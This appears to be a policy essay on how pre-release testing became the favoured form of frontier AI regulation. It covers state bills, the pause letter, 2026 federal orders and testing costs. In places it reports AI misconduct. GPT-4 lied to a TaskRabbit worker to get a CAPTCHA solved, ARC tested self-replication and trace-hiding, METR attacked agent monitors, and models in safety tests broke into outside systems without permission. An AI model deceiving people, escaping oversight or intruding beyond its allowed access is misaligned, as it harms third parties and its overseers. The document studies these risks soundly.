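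The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes. After State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Open-source developers still worried about being held liable for other people's versions of their models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, and so could miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and give the public false confidence.

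Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. The law does not require outside audits or give people harmed by a model a new way to sue.

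New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest rule before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law, then signed the act in December.

| Law | Outcome | Main duties | Who judges whether a model is safe to release |
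|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Take reasonable care, follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors | The company, which the state could sue if it judged badly and harm followed |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | The company, under its own framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | The company, under its own framework |

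The two laws that passed require companies to describe their tests and keep the commitments they write for themselves, but don't define which test results are unacceptable.

Congress may still override these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would also override state AI laws but, in exchange, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those two provisions revived ideas from the liability and licensing proposals.

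### The March 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Its best argument was that laboratories were locked in an out-of-control race, in which a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If they all stopped together, none would lose its position, and they would have time to agree on safety rules.

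As part of this plan, the letter called for independent experts to audit and oversee the shared safety rules, which were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and capability evaluations could not have met it because they cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. If governments had required developers to meet the standard before restarting, a six-month pause could have lasted for years.

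None of the leading companies paused. Altman said in April that the letter left out most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May he told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to begin in the next six months, a statement that required no change of plans and did not commit the company to waiting. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said a pause would simply benefit China. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argued in *Time* that the letter asked for too little and that the world should shut down the development of advanced AI.

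No Western government took up the request for a moratorium. In a white paper published a week after the letter's date, the British government promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new AI law for the time being. Governments wanted the economic benefits of AI, and pausing their own laboratories would not stop those abroad. Many safety researchers also accepted testing instead of a pause, partly because they hoped a bad result would later justify one.

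Proposals to stop AI development returned to Congress in September 2026, some of them far stronger than the letter. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent in the Senate for an AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). AI executives were also giving urgent warnings by then, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said they were running into "political intransigence in Washington".

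### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the Trump administration reconsidered how to handle dangerous models before their release, and again chose voluntary testing. In May the White House withdrew a first draft of its order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for a review. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners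 that receive the model next, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The government's capability evaluations are narrower in scope than the 2023 agreements. The benchmark covers hacking but not biological weapons or models that copy themselves. It is classified, so the public cannot check where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it evenly. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

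Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so this review cannot be read as a licensing scheme. (Preclearance means official approval before release.) The order's opening paragraph gives the reason, which is a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Section 3(c) does not ban licensing, however, because Congress could still create a licence by law, and agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them.

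The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model even if companies cooperate, because officials might define covered models too narrowly or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could stop a model without a licensing law. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, recounts what followed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow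 jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later.

Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained to the administration in August. They accepted that it might have had real security concerns, but asked which laws it was relying on, which officials made the decisions, what standards they used, and how a company could appeal. A licensing law would normally answer such questions in advance. There was no such law, but Anthropic had still lost permission to offer its models, and it had no published procedure for regaining it. The senators also feared that customers would move to Chinese models if access to American ones could end without notice. The voluntary framework was due to be designed by 1 August, but the government has not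 published it.

### The bill that the Senate blocked in September 2026

Warner wanted Congress to make testing compulsory. In July he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government tests of the most advanced models before deployment (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the outcome does not show how many senators opposed the bill.

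Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill co-sponsored by Warner and Brian Schatz. It would have required developers of frontier models to put safety plans in place and give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. The board would also have set enforceable technical standards. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". Schatz asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of profit.

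Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and spoke of a race with China. None of these points was an objection to testing itself. The bill's 45-day window was close to the 30 days that Trump's order already invited companies to offer, but the bill made access compulsory and gave a government body standards to enforce.

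Pressure for compulsory rules came from both parties and from outside Congress. On the day of Cruz's objection, Hawley called in the *Washington Post* for mandatory testing before deployment and said he would introduce a bill on the liability of AI companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier he and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to the Senate. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

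Cruz said he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Meanwhile, Trump was having lunch with AI executives at the White House. Roll Call reports that he and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and said that turning the promised steps into law might make sense "over time".

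## How testing matched what AI companies already did

AI companies already tested their models, whereas licensing, liability or a pause would have been unfamiliar to them. A company can normally object that a new rule would require it to hire people, build tools and change its routines, and that nobody knows whether the rule is practical. These objections are weaker if the company already follows some version of the rule, and its managers know roughly what they are agreeing to. If this explains the support for testing, companies should have most readily accepted the kinds of testing closest to what they did before 2023.

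### Benchmarks and red teaming before 2023

AI researchers have long measured progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models, often in a public ranking. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, describe how high scores came to stand for progress and how companies use them in marketing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 70.0% for the earlier GPT-3.5. OpenAI also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and found that a quarter of those in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the remaining questions and 67.0% on the full set, so the leak made little difference. People who do this work can use many of the same skills to test for dangerous abilities.

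Red teaming was a newer practice, but all three leading companies were doing it by 2022. That February, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in its image generator DALL-E 2 before release, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind automated the work by having one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and a second program flag offensive replies. The program flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies, the share rose above 40%. By then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

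For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk to its models and try to make them behave badly, then released the 38,961 attempts for others to study.

These exercises had little to do with the dangers that dominated the debate a year later. In a sample of the Anthropic attempts, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech and violence. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code from the models, although the training data had included code. They did not know whether the crowdworkers who asked for bomb-making instructions could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one, and they suggested bringing in specialist organisations. In 2022, the companies had the methods for dangerous capability evaluations but lacked much of the expertise.

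### The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training the model, and more than 50 eventually took part. They included specialists in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, and cybersecurity. Their findings appear in the system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards that OpenAI published with the technical report in March 2023. Some experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons and found that it sometimes saved them several hours without losing accuracy. Others found it poor at writing code to exploit software flaws. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

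One of the outside testers was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI called this risk speculative but thought it might arise with sufficiently advanced systems.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not the one it later released. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task.

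ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers asked whether this system could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop if it started with a cloud computer, a small amount of money and an account with a language-model service. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces on its current server.

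The test's most famous episode came from another task, which was to hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 messaged a worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that, according to ARC's full report, a human had suggested and helped with some of the steps. So although the episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly, it is weak evidence that the model could have carried out such a plan alone.

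ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it. The company cautioned in the system card that the experiments were preliminary, that the released model could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions ARC tested, and that fine-tuning might have changed the outcome. It wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

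OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for that further work. The test set a precedent for letting outsiders examine a model for catastrophic risks, but not for making its release depend on what they found. ARC also tested Anthropic's model Claude before its wider release.

### A plan for using the results

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues proposed building such tests into a company's main decisions. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at AI companies (ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic), and another, Paul Christiano, was at ARC. As early examples, the paper cited the GPT-4 test and a DeepMind project in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The proposal therefore grew partly out of work that the authors' employers had already begun.

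Alongside dangerous capability evaluations, it called for tests of a model's tendencies, which the authors named alignment evaluations. These would check, for example, whether the model resisted being shut down or pursued goals that nobody had given it. The results would feed into decisions in four areas:

- **Training.** Before a large training run, developers would test smaller or earlier models and try to forecast what the new one would be able to do. They would test again at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, they could investigate the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.
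- **Release.** Results would help determine whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Developers would widen access gradually as evidence of safety built up, and test again after significant updates. They might also need to test models before their own staff used them, for instance as coding assistants.
- **Openness.** Developers would report alarming results to other developers or to regulators, and could share their risk assessments for criticism before release.
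- **Security.** A model with dangerous abilities would need tighter protection, such as restricted access to networks and a quick way to disable it.

Much of this went beyond what companies did at the time. Schuett and colleagues looked for public evidence of each practice in their survey. They found that companies assessed risks before release, but found no public evidence of assessments before training. Companies also tended not to share results. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations doing red teaming had strong incentives not to share their findings, which could be embarrassing. Shevlane and colleagues themselves worried that shared results might alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush their own.

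The White House commitments of July 2023 stayed fairly close to existing practice. They covered red teaming before public release, which the leading companies already did, but not the newer practices of testing during training or before internal use. This fits the idea that testing was acceptable because it was familiar.

### From company practice to law

Schuett and colleagues give a simple account of how practices become law. Companies first try different ways of managing a risk. Best practices then emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and governments write the standards into law. The researchers add that these steps often happen in parallel.

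They meant their survey to help with the second step, and they took some of its statements from what companies were already doing. The statement on dangerous capability evaluations, for example, drew on OpenAI's work on GPT-4. So when respondents almost unanimously supported it, they were partly approving an existing practice. OpenAI had also published joint recommendations on deploying language models, which described "comprehensive model evaluation" as a best practice.

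The first two steps describe events up to the summer of 2023 well, but governments acted before the third had happened. Abdu and Jacobs use NIST's definition of a standard, an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised organisation usually approves. No such standard existed for testing frontier models. Biden's executive order called for red-team results before NIST had written its guidance, and the EU AI Act required standardised methods before anyone had agreed on them. California and New York later turned company practice into law by requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, still without a common standard.

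Abdu and Jacobs consider this order of events a serious fault. They argue that evaluations in other industries check whether a product meets an agreed standard, whereas in AI the evaluations came first and took the standard's place. New benchmarks appear constantly, with little agreement about which one suits which purpose, so a company can choose tests that make its model look good. The 2022 Anthropic experiment supports their point about missing agreement, because when several people rated the same attacks, their agreement on which had succeeded was only poor to fair.

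Abdu and Jacobs also suspect that companies used the immaturity of testing to put off regulation. Their example is testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aircraft and cars, and asked for money to improve measurement. But Amodei said the research was needed to make a testing and auditing regime work, which a supporter of strict rules might also say. The testimony is better evidence that governments depended on methods that companies were still inventing.

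Governments soon began to develop methods themselves, through UK AISI and its American counterpart, although the formal standards were still missing.

### Monitoring, staged release and audits

Existing practice cannot fully explain why testing became the agreed policy, because companies had other safety practices that governments could have adopted. One was monitoring how people use a model. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained programs to recognise signs of misuse so that it could enforce its rules. Another was staged release, in which a company starts with a few users and adds more as it learns. OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to a limited group of trusted users, then announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would add up to 1,000 people a week.

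There was a good case for monitoring. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. Tests designed in advance can easily miss unexpected misuse. In the GovAI survey, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should monitor their systems, the same share as for testing. Staged release scored lower, averaging 1.3 out of 2. Schuett and colleagues suggest this may be because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Yet testing was the practice that all four official texts of 2023 included.

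Testing probably gained support partly because companies can do it even if they publish a model's weights, as Meta did, and so cannot monitor how people use it. It probably also helped that testing can produce results before the public has the model, whereas monitoring and staged release produce evidence only once people are using it. Governments that want early warning therefore have a reason to prefer testing.

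Familiarity also does not easily explain the support for outside audits. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced plans to commission audits of its models, but found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Audits still had almost as much support in the survey as dangerous capability evaluations, so experts were willing to back a practice that was not yet in regular use. Familiarity seems to better explain the kind of testing that companies accepted, done before release by their own staff and outsiders they chose, than why people wanted testing in the first place.

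### Company testing in 2025 and 2026

ARC, an outside group, had run exploratory tests on GPT-4, and OpenAI soon made the same questions part of its own routine, using repeatable tests with scores. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a similar set of tasks, including getting an open-source language model running through a cloud account. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but scored 0% over 100 trials.

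Meanwhile, outsiders moved on to examining the companies' reasoning. ARC's evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the people using it. That month it also summarised its review of the methods behind gpt-oss, OpenAI's release of open-weight models. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In reviews like these, METR judges whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions, which a test score alone cannot show. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

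California now requires the kind of report that OpenAI published voluntarily for GPT-4 in 2023, and the European Union requires the testing itself. Outside review still goes beyond what either requires. But METR can examine only what a company agrees to show it, whereas the European Commission can now demand access.

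## What testing cost the companies

Companies may also have accepted testing because it was a small burden. A safety policy takes money to carry out, and it can also require an AI company to release a model later than planned, reveal secrets, or give up the final say over the release. The testing that companies accepted in 2023 mainly required money, which is usually the smallest of these four burdens.

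| Cost to the company | Testing as agreed in 2023 | Licensing | Liability | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying it out | The tests themselves | Tests, applications and lawyers | Insurance, legal fees and any damages | Staff and computers that cannot train stronger models |
| Delay | None, if testing fits the planned schedule | As long as the agency takes | None required, though a cautious company may wait | Six months or more for the next model |
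| Secrets | Whatever the company chooses to show | Whatever the agency asks for | Whatever a court orders it to disclose | Enough to prove that training has stopped |
| Control of the release | The company keeps it | The agency can refuse | The company keeps it but pays for harm | The company cannot choose when to build its next model |

Companies protected their secrets by controlling how outsiders could use a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Testers who work this way never see the model's weights. A company applying for a licence could not set such terms, because the licensing agency could withhold the licence until it got the information it wanted.

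A company that sets its own release date can also limit the delay from testing, because it can stop testing when that date arrives.

### The price of running the tests

The cheapest tests use fixed questions. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running one model through HELM, a broad set of language tests, cost between $85 and $10,926 in usage fees in 2022. Tests of agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, cost more. Comparing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. Agents' results vary between attempts, and running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000. These benchmarks cover ordinary skills such as programming and web browsing, but automated hacking tests use computing in much the same way.

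Expert red teaming is harder to price because companies rarely publish what they pay. A hypothetical team of 50 experts, each working 100 hours at $200 an hour, would cost $1 million. Test materials can cost as much as people. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

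Studies with human participants take the longest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

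The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), and took four people more than a year. METR considers cost a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such studies. It also puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models, at $2.9 million, so a written test can cost more than a laboratory trial. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (May 2025) estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

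Training a frontier language model costs far more than the biology trial. Hugging Face uses a range of $50 million to $100 million for training one, so the trial costs 2% to 4% as much. Companies can also share the cost of a trial, and adding another model to it is fairly cheap.

### The price of a delay

The figures above allow a rough comparison between the cost of testing and the cost of waiting. A company that paid for a new biology trial ($1.9 million), the full set of repeated agent tests ($0.32 million), ten unpublished software flaws at the top price ($1 million) and the assumed team of 50 experts ($1 million) would spend about $4.2 million. This is a generous budget for one model, since the agent tests covered nine.

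*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) provides estimates that help gauge the cost of waiting for a company like OpenAI. By these estimates, OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the 127 days when GPT-5 was its leading model, or $47 million a day. It kept about 30% of this as gross profit after paying for the computing that served its users.

But the $6 billion came from all of OpenAI's products, and a delay postpones only the new model's revenue, since customers keep paying for the older models. The cost of a delay is therefore the number of days, times daily revenue, times the share of revenue that depends on the new model, times the profit margin. Nobody outside the company knows that share, so the table shows the cost at three possible values. The 30-day and 90-day delays match the review periods in Trump's June 2026 order and in its withdrawn draft.

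| Share of revenue that depends on the new model | Gross profit lost in 30 days | Gross profit lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 million | $13 million |
| 10% | $42 million | $127 million |
| 25% | $106 million | $317 million |

Even a 30-day delay costs more than the whole test programme if the new model accounts for more than about 1% of revenue. If the model accounts for 10%, the 30-day delay costs ten times as much as the tests, and the longer delay costs thirty times as much.

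These estimates assume that the company loses the revenue for good. If it earned the same money a month later, the cost would be much smaller. But a frontier model earns most while it has few equals, and rivals keep releasing models during a delay. Sevilla and colleagues note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that every week of delay shortens the few months in which a company can recover its training costs. A 90-day delay would have used up 71% of GPT-5's time as OpenAI's leading model. A pause that bound every company would remove the rivals' advantage, but a six-month pause would last longer than GPT-5 held that position.

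The gap between the cost of a delay and the cost of testing was smaller at 2023 revenue levels. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an illustration in which a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it the next year. At the same 30% margin, a 30-day delay would cost about $5 million, roughly the price of the test programme. But companies had no such programme in 2023. The biology trial was two years away, and their tests consisted mostly of fixed questions and conversations with experts.

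Testing need not delay a release if it runs alongside other work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, which left time for outside experts to test it. There is also little sign that European testing duties have delayed or blocked releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026 and found 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or UK late or not at all. It attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. However, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's testing duty in that period, so the duty had not yet had its full effect on companies.

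### What the companies gained

Testing let companies present themselves as responsible while they continued to release models. The benefit to their reputation did not last, at least with the public. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

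Companies probably gained more from their influence over the rules. Regulators who want to require testing have to start from the tests that exist, and companies designed many of those. Companies also help pay for new tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

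A fixed cost can also hurt smaller rivals. The $4.2 million programme is less than 0.1% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5, but it would take 42% of a start-up's $10 million budget. The 2023 agreements spared most small companies because they covered only the most powerful models. The burden falls more clearly on independent testers. Hugging Face warns that universities, journalists and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. High prices are therefore more likely to have protected the large companies from outside scrutiny than from competition.

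### Whether companies backed testing to avoid stricter law

Critics accuse companies of supporting voluntary testing to prevent binding rules. The companies had a financial motive, since a mandatory delay could cost them many times as much as the tests.

The best evidence for the charge comes from after 2023. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Altman stopped asking for a licensing agency. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on the same day that a Republican senator blocked a bill for mandatory testing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to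 MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. The donations show that the industry had ties to the president, but they don't show what the donors wanted from him.

The events of 2022 and 2023 fit the charge less well. OpenAI recruited GPT-4's outside testers in August 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI a pressing matter for Congress. In 2023 Altman and Microsoft asked for licensing, a stricter policy than testing, though critics suspected that they wanted it to keep out competitors. Companies have also differed from one another. Anthropic came to view SB 1047 mostly favourably. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the 2026 accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the accord as proof that the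 companies were accepting responsibility.

The whole record better supports a narrower charge, that companies began testing for their own reasons and several later defended voluntary testing against laws that would have given someone else a say over their models. Even if every company signed a voluntary agreement in good faith, the agreement would still delay legislation, because a government that can point to it is under less pressure to pass a law.

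### Less time for testing

Testing can delay a release, which gives companies a reason to cut it short. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its testing more efficient. METR wrote in February 2026 that companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. In July some outside testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks.

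The evidence for an industry-wide trend is patchy. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen based on an AI model's research and the author's spot checks, notes that many companies had outsiders test a model without disclosing how long the testers had. But the reports fit the arithmetic above, because cutting a week of testing saves a company little on the tests themselves but may prevent a large loss of sales.

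The pressure makes the most informative studies harder to run, because an eight-week trial does not fit into a gap of a few days. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check the quicker tests. METR accepts that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which the company cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

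Cheaper tests can also mislead because, as UK AISI found, a fixed limit on computing cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Cottier points out that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of nine to 900 each year. An ability that only an expensive test can reveal today may soon be cheap for anyone to use.

Outside testers have little power to ask for more time, because a company can withdraw their access. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

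### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

By 2026 testing had also become a legal risk. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands and that the inquiry began that summer. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

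The FTC can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new AI law for this inquiry. If a company advertises a model as safe when its own tests suggest otherwise, it may have deceived its customers. Breaking a promise to test could also be deceptive. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). But the demands are an early step to gather evidence before any lawsuit.

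Testing itself had caused some of the trouble. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during a safety test. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, argues that a model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine it well before release. That would be a greater burden on companies, because they would have to give testers access to unfinished products.

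A company that looks for dangers leaves a written record of what it knew. Participants in GovAI's workshop warned in May 2023 that disclosed risks might count against a company in court. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such records can hurt a company far more than the price of the tests. They also give it a reason to test less or write less down, although a company with no records would struggle to show that it had been careful. The low cost of testing can help explain why companies agreed to it in 2023, but they also accepted more legal risk than their promises suggested.

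### The White House accord of September 2026

The companies nevertheless made new promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should oversee the work and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

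The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

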